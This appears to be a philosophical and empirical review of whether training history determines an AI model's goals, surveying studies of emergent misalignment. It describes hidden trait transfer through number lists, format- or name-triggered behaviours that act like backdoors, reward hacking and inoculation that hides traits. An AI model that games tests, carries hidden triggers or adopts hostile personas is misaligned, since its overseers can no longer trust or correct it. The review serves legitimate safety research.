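Two training runs can also arrive at the same weights independently. Take a model with one weight, y = wx, that starts at w = 0. One developer trains it on the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), which are prices: one apple costs £2 and two cost £4. Another developer trains the same model on the single point (3, 6), because three hours of snowfall left 6 centimetres of snow. Let the loss be half the squared error, averaged over the data. The gradients are:

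apples: [1 × (w − 2) + 2 × (2w − 4)] / 2 = 2.5(w − 2)

snow: 3 × (3w − 6) = 9(w − 2)

Both are zero only when w is 2. With a step size of 0.1, the two runs get there at different speeds:

| Updates | w in the apple model | w in the snow model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 1.98 |
| 4 | 1.367 | 1.9998 |
| 29 | 1.9995 | 2.0000 |

If the developers stop after 29 updates and round the weight to three decimal places, they save identical files. Each model returns 10 when given the input 5.

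One can argue that the first model's answer means £10 and the second's means 10 centimetres. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* compares the brain to a machine that takes a mould of any object put into it and produces a small plastic model. If the object was a brown hat, the plastic model represents the shape of that hat, because the hat was its template. Training software is also meant to make weights match a template, which was apple prices for the first model and snowfall for the second. If apples go up to £3, the apple model will give false prices, while the snow model will be no worse than before.

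On the view that a model's present organisation is what counts, both models double a number, and people decide what the number is about. If someone swapped the files overnight, so that the shop's till ran the snow model, customers would still pay the same amount. A history-based theorist can say that the shopkeeper's purposes give the file a new, derived function, but then the original training no longer determines what the model is about.

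Neither model aims at anything in Butlin's sense, because their only feedback was the correct answer and their outputs never affected later inputs. A difference in goals would require something more like two coding assistants with identical weights, one trained with rewards for passing tests and the other with rewards for programmers' approval. A habit of checking that loops stop at the right point would have the function of getting loops right in both assistants. But if each also contains a state that leads it to work out what its graders reward and then do that, then on the selected-effects theory, that state's function could be passing tests in one assistant and winning approval in the other. If a task forced a choice between passing tests and winning approval, both assistants would choose the same way, so one would fail at its own goal.

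Two separate training runs with billions of weights would never produce identical models by accident, but a developer could easily make models with the same weights and different histories. Methods such as GRPO provide no learning signal when every attempt at a task succeeds. A developer could therefore add a thousand tasks that the model always solves and end up with the same weights, provided no other part of the update rule changed them. A history-based theory needn't find any difference in function between the two models, because the extra tasks don't explain why any weight has its value.

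### Weights produced by chance

A computer could also pick w at random. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values, so repeated random picks would probably produce 2 before long. To match a language model with seven billion such weights, the computer would have to get 112 billion bits right at once, so Papineau can treat a randomly produced match as imaginary. A one-weight model really can be matched this way, but it has no beliefs or desires on any theory.

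If a developer then trains the lucky model on the apple prices, the weight doesn't change, because the model's error is already zero. But training would have corrected the weight if it had been wrong, and Lalor thinks something like this can be enough for content. In Lalor's example, Swampman appears just as the original man is about to shoo away a fly, so both start to wave a hand. Swampman will soon stop unless a fly near him keeps him waving, in which case his state comes to be about the fly. On this view, content depends on a suitable causal reason why a structure stays in place, and natural selection is only one such reason. The lucky weight could therefore come to represent apple prices by going through training unchanged.

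According to Lalor, Millikan and Neander take the stricter view that a creature without an evolutionary past can't even begin to learn. Neander says Swampman could at best "replica-learn". Neural networks usually start from random weights and have no evolutionary past, so on this view any content they have must depend on the purposes of the people who designed the training.

| Theory | Exact copy | Edit by hand | Same weights from different runs | Weights from chance |
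| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Millikan | Same functions as the original | Function derived from the editor's purpose | Functions can differ | No functions |
| Dretske | Same contents, if the original's learning counts | No content until the model learns to use the new part | Contents can differ | No content before learning |
| Shea | Same functions | Function from design | Functions can differ | No functions before training |
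| Present organisation | Same as the original | Whatever the model now does | No difference | Same as a trained model |

The AI researcher Abram Demski has defended a version of teleosemantics in which Swampman has meaningful thoughts from the start. Demski takes the meaning of something to be whatever it has been optimised to reflect, but doesn't require that anything actually optimised it. We only need to be able to predict the thing well by assuming that it serves a purpose, and we'd predict Swampman very well by assuming that his brain keeps track of his surroundings. A drawback is that drifting space dust would also mean something if it happened to form "1+1=2". Demski sees a reasonable case for the historical version too, which excludes the dust, and regards the choice between them as fairly open.

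One commenter said that Demski's version is no longer teleosemantics, which was meant to exclude such accidents. The commenter also thought that present structure could separate Swampman from the dust, because Swampman has mechanisms that produce and use his states and the dust does not. Another objected that a person formed at random would almost certainly talk nonsense, so if we imagine a Swampman who makes sense, we have selected him ourselves. The same applies to random weights. A developer who generates thousands of sets and keeps the one that fits the apple prices has selected it in an ordinary way.

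### What history adds to a forecast

Suppose we know a model's weights, the program that runs them, the input, and the sampling method, which is how the program picks each token from the model's probabilities. Then its history makes no difference to what we should expect:

P(output | weights, input, sampling, history) = P(output | weights, input, sampling)

In statistical terms, the weights screen off the history, which means that once we know the weights and the input, the history doesn't help us predict the output. We have to specify the input because the history can help us predict what it will be. For example, someone will probably give the snow model a number of hours. If the model is still learning, we also need to know the update rule and the new data.

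Papineau concedes the same point about minds. Suppose someone uses an old bicycle as a spinning wheel. If you know only that it can spin cotton, learning that it began as a bicycle tells you a lot, because it explains the quirks that make it spin badly. If you already knew everything it could do, its origin would tell you nothing more about its abilities. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* similarly lets us say that Swampman expects to find Davidson's house around the corner. His brain happens to match the neighbourhood, so the description predicts where he will walk, even if the expectation has no content in the full sense.

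Anyone who knows that w is 2 can predict everything the one-weight model will do. They could work out that value just from knowing that a developer successfully trained the model on (3, 6), so in this case the history is as useful as the weight. With a language model, people may have all the weights and still be unable to work out all its behaviour from them. They can run the model on any input they choose, but there are too many possible inputs to try them all. If they know that some of its training tasks rewarded guessing login credentials, they know which inputs to try first.

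The evidential claim therefore applies only to people who can't work out everything a model's weights will do. If they could, the model's history wouldn't help them predict its behavior, but the constitutive claim might still be true. The two coding assistants could have different goals, just as one of two identical burns can be a sunburn and the other not, depending on what caused them. That difference would affect which of their actions count as failures, but it wouldn't help a company predict what either assistant will do with control of its test server, because both will do the same thing.

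## Experiments in which fine-tuning data misled predictions about goals

People who can't predict a language model's behaviour from its weights often look at its fine-tuning data instead. A fine-tuning set may contain only a few thousand examples, so one person can read them all. But since 2025 researchers have described several cases in which someone who had read every example would still have predicted the model's behaviour incorrectly.

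A prediction about a system's goals based on its training data can fail because the data fit several goals equally well, as the CoinRun levels fit both reaching the coin and running right. It can also fail because the reader overlooked something the data implied. Or the outcome may depend on the starting model, so that the same examples make one model hostile and barely change another. More than one of these can apply to the same experiment, but reading the data more carefully helps only if there was something in it to find.

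### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025, and *Nature* published a version of it in 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming tasks. Users asked for ordinary Python code, and the assistant gave them code with security flaws and no warning (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The trained model wrote insecure code, as a reader of the data would expect, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

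They also trained two kinds of comparison model, neither of which became broadly hostile. One learned from the same requests answered with secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class.

The insecure code was identical in two of the three datasets, so the code alone can't explain the result. In one dataset the assistant harmed users by hiding security flaws in their programs, while in the other it helped a teacher by providing the flawed examples they had asked for. A reader who checked only the code would have missed this difference, and even one who noticed it couldn't have been sure of the outcome, because "write insecure Python" and "harm the people you talk to" both fit the data.

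The effect was smaller than usually reported. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the usual figure of 20% misaligned answers comes from eight questions the original researchers chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions they had registered in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and got the same result, but of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, became misaligned in both of their training runs. The effect therefore depends on the starting model, and larger models were generally affected more. When given a sentence to complete about being betrayed by a trusted person, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but wrote about confronting the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

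The length of training mattered too. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before any misalignment appeared, and Schreiber and Goldstein could usually avoid it by stopping training early. Someone who knew the data and the starting model but not the number of training steps could still have guessed wrong. Training on reckless medical advice, by contrast, made all 12 models score worse on the same test, and stopping early didn't help much, perhaps because much of the test was about harm and safety.

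*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining data, including one that had seen extra material about aligned AI. Before fine-tuning, some of the models gave far fewer misaligned answers than others, but all four became misaligned when fine-tuned on any of three harmful datasets.

Another experiment also weakens the comparison with the security class. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the version of the data in which users ask for insecure code, then put the standard questions inside a note about preparing materials for a class. The models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with the note and almost never without it. Models trained on secure code almost never gave misaligned answers in either case. In GPT-4o, the rate with the note was only 0.3%.

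### Whether hostile answers show a goal

A few alarming answers to eight questions are weak evidence of a goal, and the number of alarming answers depends on how they are scored. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored one set of answers several times, using different judge models and different cut-offs for a bad answer. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

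They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on data that was odd but harmless. It gave misaligned answers 5.88% of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 4.52% of the time after training on toilet-themed answers. They suggest that unusual data may weaken a model's earlier safety training without giving it a new goal. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, interpret a similar result differently. They found that training on unpopular tastes produced misalignment and training on popular ones didn't, and they think the model associates unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, with something malign. Most people reading the data would not have thought of either explanation.

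*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and hostility to humans, in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had increased, so a single score can't show that two models have acquired the same goal. How far a trait spreads may still be somewhat predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports a regular relationship between a trait's rate inside the training domain and its rate outside it.

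Sometimes the hostility appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Several narrow motives could produce this pattern, as could a habit of imitating whatever kind of text the prompt resembles, but a single hostile goal that operated everywhere wouldn't.

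### Bird names and biographical facts

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described an effect they called weird generalization. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The model then took on the outlook of someone from the nineteenth century in conversations about other things, whereas a reader of the training data would predict only out-of-date knowledge of birds.

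The names fit both a speaker who uses old words for birds and one who lives in the 1830s. A reader of the training data could have noticed that every answer suggested when the speaker lived, but would still have had to guess how much else from that period the model would adopt. That seems to depend on the starting model, because Betley and colleagues found a much weaker effect in open models. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models on 600 examples with old names. A judge that the researchers considered lenient rated at most 10% of the models' answers as sounding nineteenth-century.

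The other main experiment used 90 questions and answers about personal matters, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. None of the answers was harmful (one gave Wagner as a favourite composer), but all of them matched the life of Adolf Hitler. Each of the 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. After training, GPT-4.1 normally behaved like ChatGPT, but it often answered as Hitler when a prompt asked for that format.

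Here the reader's mistake was mostly to overlook what the data implied. A person who approved the examples one at a time would have found nothing wrong, but a historian who read all 90 together would probably have recognised Hitler. It is less clear what the model learned. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked the model its name, it gave Hitler's name 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Using the name doesn't show that a model shares Hitler's aims, and even the misaligned answers might come from playing a role that the format triggered.

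### Preferences passed through numbers

In the bird and biography experiments, the examples at least had something to do with the result. Alex Cloud and colleagues removed even that connection in 2025, in experiments on what they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
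2. They throw away any answer that contains something other than numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student", a copy of the original model that never received the instruction, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats more frequently than before. Reading the lists more carefully wouldn't have helped anyone predict this, since Cloud and colleagues had already used other language models to look for the preference in the data and failed to find it. The result depends on the starting model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) report that a preference for owls passed between models derived from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

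A toy model shows how this could happen. Suppose a single weight u determines two outputs, a number equal to 2u and a liking for cats equal to u. In the original model u is 1, so the number is 2 and the liking is 1. Telling the teacher to love cats has the same effect as raising u to 1.5, which also raises its number to 3. A student that starts with u at 1 and learns to output 3 must raise u to 1.5, so its liking for cats rises too. A different model whose number is 3u, also with u at 1, already outputs 3, so training on the teacher's numbers changes nothing.

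The link between cats and numbers in this example is an accident of how the model is built. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether the same is true of real models. A cat-loving teacher might instead favour the number nine because people say that cats have nine lives. If so, adding random noise to the weights should blur the association and weaken the effect. When Hadley and Gultepe added the same noise to teacher and student, the effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model. This suggests that accidental links play a large part, though it doesn't show that they are the only cause.

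Nief and colleagues argue that the effect comes from fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The addition's "rank" determines how complicated a change it can make. They found that the effect was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the prompt used in training and in 12.9% under an empty one. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

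Other results don't fit this account neatly. Clarke and colleagues trained all the weights of a Gemma model and passed on a habit of answering in German, but in most runs the habit had disappeared by the end. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students named the teacher's animal almost every time. The effect evidently occurs in some set-ups, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

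A favourite animal is a trivial goal, so it matters whether more serious goals can pass between models this way. In *Beyond Owls*, researchers pushed a teacher model towards forms of cheating at chess such as overwriting the position on the board. A student trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that hadn't been pushed towards cheating. However, this student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain far more information than the numbers themselves.

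No one could have predicted these results from the numbers alone, but they would have been less surprising to someone who knew the whole training history, including the starting weights and where the data came from.

### Reward hacking and inoculation

Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way that the developers didn't intend, as the coding assistant does when it returns 7 to satisfy a faulty test. Someone who read its training records might predict that it would also hack rewards on other programming tasks. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models became misaligned more broadly when they learned to hack rewards during the kind of reinforcement learning used for the company's products. After later training on human feedback, some of the misalignment remained, but only in certain contexts.

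They also tried telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this inoculation prompting reduced the broader misalignment by 75–90%.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) examined the same idea in supervised fine-tuning, where researchers can change the prompts and keep the responses the same. They trained a small Qwen model on programs that passed the one test shown in the prompt by returning its expected value. With ordinary prompts, the model learned this shortcut. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on the given test, the model used the shortcut much less once the request was removed after training. With two of the four wordings of the request, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, although every program in the data used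 the shortcut. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in another programming language, worked much worse.

In the simplest demonstration, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned to do both. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompt, the model answered in English after training, often in capitals.

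Their explanation is that an instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less to change. In next-word prediction, if a model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01, the gradient of the loss with respect to that word's score is 0.01 − 1, or −0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the gradient is −0.05, and training pushes the model towards Spanish about twenty times less strongly. The instruction doesn't make capital letters any more likely, so the model still has to learn those.

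This also helps to explain why requests for a security class made such a difference. A reader who looked only at the responses would have missed the part of the data that determined how much the model had to change. But reading the prompts isn't always enough. Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a small model from learning to agree with users' wrong answers in mathematics. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well as an inoculation, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective, which few people would have predicted.

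Inoculation can also hide a trait instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models seemed mostly well behaved, but gave misaligned answers when given harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on models trained with secure code. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions. When given the training prompt, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training data and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written it. The problem may be smaller in reinforcement learning, which also trains a model on its own attempts.

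### Diluted data

In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues showed that suspicious examples can be unsafe when mixed with plenty of clean data, even if training a model on those examples alone has no apparent effect. A developer who tests the examples only on their own could therefore wrongly conclude that they are safe.

Researchers told a Qwen3-8B model to answer only in German and had it continue number lists for a user called Michael. Another copy of the model, without that instruction, continued lists for users with other names or no name. None of the lists contained any German. A student model trained on 5,000 of Michael's lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 of the other copy's lists to the training data, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and answered everyone else in English. Training longer on Michael's lists alone didn't have this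 effect.

The same thing happened with other data:

| Suspicious examples | Behaviour measured | Suspicious examples alone | With clean examples added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number lists for Michael | German answers to Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Old bird names for Michael | Nineteenth-century answers to Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Reward hacks with an inoculation prompt | Misaligned answers under that prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% |

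For comparison, the untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the inoculation prompt.

In the suspicious data, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so the model could link German to either. Clarke and colleagues suggest that it mostly links German to the task, which is the more prominent of the two. The link then has no effect in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists. The clean examples contain the same task without the hidden German influence, so the model has to attribute the influence to the name. They express this in a simple formula:

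strength of the trait = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

In this formula, p is the number of suspicious examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely they resemble each other, from 0 to 1. The constant a is the model's resistance to linking the trait to the task, and c is its resistance to linking the trait to the name. With illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, and with 5,000 suspicious examples, the strength is 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

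The suspicious examples alone didn't determine what the model would learn. Removing that ambiguity gave the model a trait its developers didn't want, whereas in CoinRun, moving the coin in a few levels removed a similar ambiguity and produced the intended goal. This dataset also shows why reading data in parts can mislead, since neither part produced the trait by itself.

The finding has limits. The language models were small, and almost all the experiments used LoRA. A Gemma model learned to answer Michael in German without any clean data once it was trained on about 50,000 suspicious lists, which the formula doesn't explain. The increase in misalignment was also modest, and it fell to almost nothing when the clean examples were mathematics problems instead of tasks like those in the suspicious data.

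### Answers that contradict a model's beliefs

Also in November 2026, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues reported in *Knowingly Wrong* that training on false but harmless answers can have a similar effect to training on insecure code. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A slightly wrong answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. When the wrong answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme, with little loss of general ability. Someone reading the training data would have expected a model that gets things wrong. Models trained on correct answers showed no such rise.

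After training, the models gave wrong answers in their own words but still favoured the right ones in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think this conflict causes the misalignment, because the model has learned to say things it doesn't believe. The experiment alone can't establish this, because an absurd answer is harder to believe than a subtle mistake but also looks more like the work of someone deliberately misleading people.

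They therefore ran a second experiment with 12 recent events, each with a false outcome. One dataset came from a model told to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent story in which the outcome was true. They removed the instructions and the story before training, so both datasets contained only questions and answers that stated the same falsehood. Training on the story-based dataset produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. In general, the more a model's internal activity still favoured the truth after training, the more misaligned it was, although a fact about Pluto didn't fit the pattern.

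This is better evidence for their explanation, but the two datasets also differed in wording, and a simple classifier could tell them apart. The measure of misalignment, a judge's verdict on answers to fixed questions, also has the weaknesses Gupta and colleagues describe.

If the explanation is right, a reader could partly anticipate the effect by asking what the model believed before fine-tuning, since the same sentence can contradict what one model knows and be new information to another. Automatic checks of the text didn't help. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any of the false-fact datasets, though it and a second checker flagged 76–99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. Developers who update a model with a true but surprising fact might run the same risk, because the update also contradicts what the model has learned. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues haven't yet tested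 this with events after a model's training data ended.

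## Whether fuller knowledge of training makes goals predictable

Those who think training history is a good guide to a model's goals can reply that these predictions failed because they used too little of that history. A person reading the fine-tuning data saw a few thousand examples, but the model had already trained on trillions of tokens of other text, which affected what it learned from the new examples. On this view, training on insecure code makes a model hostile because of what it had already learned from human text about people who secretly sabotage programs.

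### Characters learned in pretraining

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set out in February 2026, develops this reply. To predict how a story continues, a language model needs some idea of what the people in it want and believe. Pretraining therefore teaches it to imitate a great many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional villains and earlier chatbots. Post-training changes which of them the model is likely to play when it acts as the assistant. If the training data contain answer y to request x, characters who would give that answer become more probable:

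probability after training ∝ probability before × probability that the character answers x with y

Suppose a model initially assigns 99% probability to the assistant being a helpful programmer and 1% to its being a saboteur. When a user asks for ordinary code, the helpful programmer leaves a security flaw in it 2% of the time and the saboteur 80% of the time. One flawed example raises the saboteur's probability to 29%, and a second raises it to 94%. But if the user had asked for flawed code to use in a class, both characters would have supplied it, and the saboteur's probability would have stayed at 1%. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why a legitimate request prevents most of the hostility and why inoculation prompting works. Their theory also specifies part of what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors.

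Taken literally, the formula predicts more misalignment than was observed. After 6,000 flawed examples, the probability of the helpful programmer would be close to zero, yet the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only a minority of the time. Other characters, such as one who sabotages code but is otherwise pleasant, might explain some of the gap. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only updates probabilities in this way.

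The theory makes predictions that developers could check. Suppose they want a model to keep its system prompt confidential. They could train it to say that it doesn't know what the prompt contains, or that it can't share the prompt. Both answers keep the secret, but only the first is a lie, so the theory predicts that training on that answer will make the assistant more willing to lie about other things.

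It also predicts that the goals a model claims to have will often be familiar from human writing. When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which mentioned not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a common goal for AIs in stories about takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal.

Behaviour unlike that of any human or fictional character would count against the theory. Models seem to have behaved this way. They have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and certain meaningless strings of text make them comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues answer that the model is then playing its character badly, as a novelist who knows no chemistry might have an expert give the wrong boiling point for water. This may be correct, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because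 almost any strange behaviour could be explained as a bad performance.

A goal that the system had but none of its characters shared would be a more serious problem. Marks and colleagues imagine developers who reward a model for keeping users engaged. The model might learn to switch to whichever character each user finds most engaging, and the system would then steer towards engagement even if none of the characters had that goal.

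Marks and colleagues also report a result that doesn't fit the simplest version of their theory. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the model likes (a probability puzzle) and one it dislikes (planning to poison a city's water). The model had to continue the user's sentence, not answer it. It wrote "heads", which meant the puzzle, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many such messages, the pretrained model usually gave each about 50%. The assistant's preferences had therefore affected text written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's traits may influence everything the model writes, but they leave open how much of a model's behaviour its character explains.

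### Looking for the characters inside a model

If fine-tuning brings out a character that the model could already play, researchers should be able to find traces of it beforehand. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for them in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

1. Nadaf had the model process the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful.
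2. The difference in internal activity gave a few directions for each of four subjects, including code and sport. The directions overlapped heavily between subjects.
3. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing these directions from its activity throughout.

| Removed during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | Without the removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persona directions, from the model's activity | 0.0% | 27.7% |
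| Random directions, from the model's activity | 27.5% | 27.7% |
| Persona directions, from the weight updates | 26.6% | 26.7% |

Adding the directions to the original model's activity, without fine-tuning, caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned. Together these results are good evidence that the broad misalignment depended on something already in the model. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the harmful advice, so the model may have lost the ability to play any bad character. Nadaf also extracted the directions from a model that had been through post-training, which leaves open whether pretraining produced them. All the measurements come from one model.

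The last row of the table suggests that a model can come to use these persona directions without its weights changing much along them. In models that were already misaligned, the directions made up only 0.3% of the total change in the weights, so a developer who looked only at what fine-tuning had changed could easily miss them.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to find the text from which models had learned such characters. In four open models, they found patterns of activity that harmful fine-tuning had strengthened, including patterns linked to sarcasm and manipulation. Artificially strengthening one of these patterns in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Because the models' pretraining data are secret, they then searched a million web documents from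 a public collection that probably resembles those data. Many of the documents that activated the patterns most were about fictional villains and people who dominate others.

Fine-tuning models on documents like these mostly didn't bring out the villains that such documents may have taught them about. When Vetter and colleagues presented the human-written documents as an assistant's answers, at most 4.58% of the trained models' answers were misaligned, and in that case about a third were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new requests and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on these made up to 10.42% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, with less than a tenth incoherent. Dialogues based on random documents gave 3.96% at the same step size, so the content mattered as well as the form. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's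 role, and that ordinary web text does this poorly.

They knew of no case in which human-written data had caused broad misalignment, but *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes one. The study fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from a public website, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. The persona explanation doesn't easily explain the effect of the upvoted answers, because good chemistry answers don't seem characteristic of a villainous persona. Another possible explanation is that further training of any kind weakens a model's earlier safety training.

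Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to play characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the extreme ends of the scale 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. It also answered less consistently when asked the same question again as the same person. Knowing which characters a model learned in pretraining would therefore not be enough to predict the result of fine-tuning.

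### Why the broad lesson can be easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to play a character who is reckless about everything or one who is reckless only about medicine. Anna Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that training reaches the general solution more easily than the narrow one. According to a summary by Zhang and colleagues, they supported this with measures of how efficient and stable each solution is.

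A toy model illustrates efficiency. Let g be a weight connected to machinery that already affects recklessness on every subject, and m a weight that affects only medical answers:

recklessness about medicine = 4g + m

recklessness about other subjects = 4g

Both weights, g and m, start at 0, and developers train the model on medical questions until its recklessness about medicine reaches 1. Gradient descent changes g four times as fast as m, so training ends with g at 0.235 and m at 0.059. Recklessness about other subjects is then 0.94. The narrow solution, with g at 0 and m at 1, fits the medical data equally well but requires changing the weights about four times as much. That larger change would improve the fit only if the developers added harmless answers on other subjects to the training data.

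The number 4 stands for what earlier training left in the model. If it were 0.25, the same medical data would produce a recklessness of only 0.06 on other subjects. Someone who had read all the data but didn't know this number couldn't predict the result.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying how the step size changed during training on risky financial advice. No schedule they tried produced a model that learned the advice just as well but behaved meaningfully better on other topics.

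Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the lesson is narrower than it looks. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity on each of 822 prompts from real users was from its average activity on the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts tended to get the most harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

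Li and colleagues found that misalignment was about half as common when they put the same content into code instead of requests for advice. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't give a model a general evil persona. This counts against a simple version of the persona theory, but Marks and colleagues explicitly deny that the assistant must be one coherent character in every context. A model could become more likely to play a villain but still do so mainly in conversations that resemble its training data.

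### Explaining a result and forecasting it

Marks and colleagues explained why training a model on obsolete bird names leads it to express nineteenth-century opinions, after other researchers had already found the effect. A model could adopt so many characters that it's much easier to find one that fits a known result than to predict which one will appear. Biderman and colleagues use a prediction of Darwin's as an example of the harder task. In 1862 he examined an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar tube nearly 30 centimetres long, and predicted that there was a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

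The measure used by Li and colleagues comes closer to a forecast, because it depends only on the model before fine-tuning. But they reported the correlation for each network's best-performing layer, which they could identify only afterwards, although many other layers showed the same pattern. The measure also ranks prompts by how badly fine-tuning will affect them, but doesn't predict how misaligned the model will be overall. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could account for 20–50% of the variation between questions in its later scores, but their predictions required the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions.

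*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) tested how well Claude could forecast the way fine-tuning a model on one trait would change its other traits. The forecasts had a correlation of about 0.21 to 0.35 with the results, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Giving Claude a theory of how training generalizes didn't clearly help. Two experimental shortcuts did better. One was to ask for the trait in a system prompt and see what else changed, and the other was to look at how other models had responded to the same fine-tuning. Models also forecast their own changes poorly, even when the question first asked them to consider the persona selection theory.

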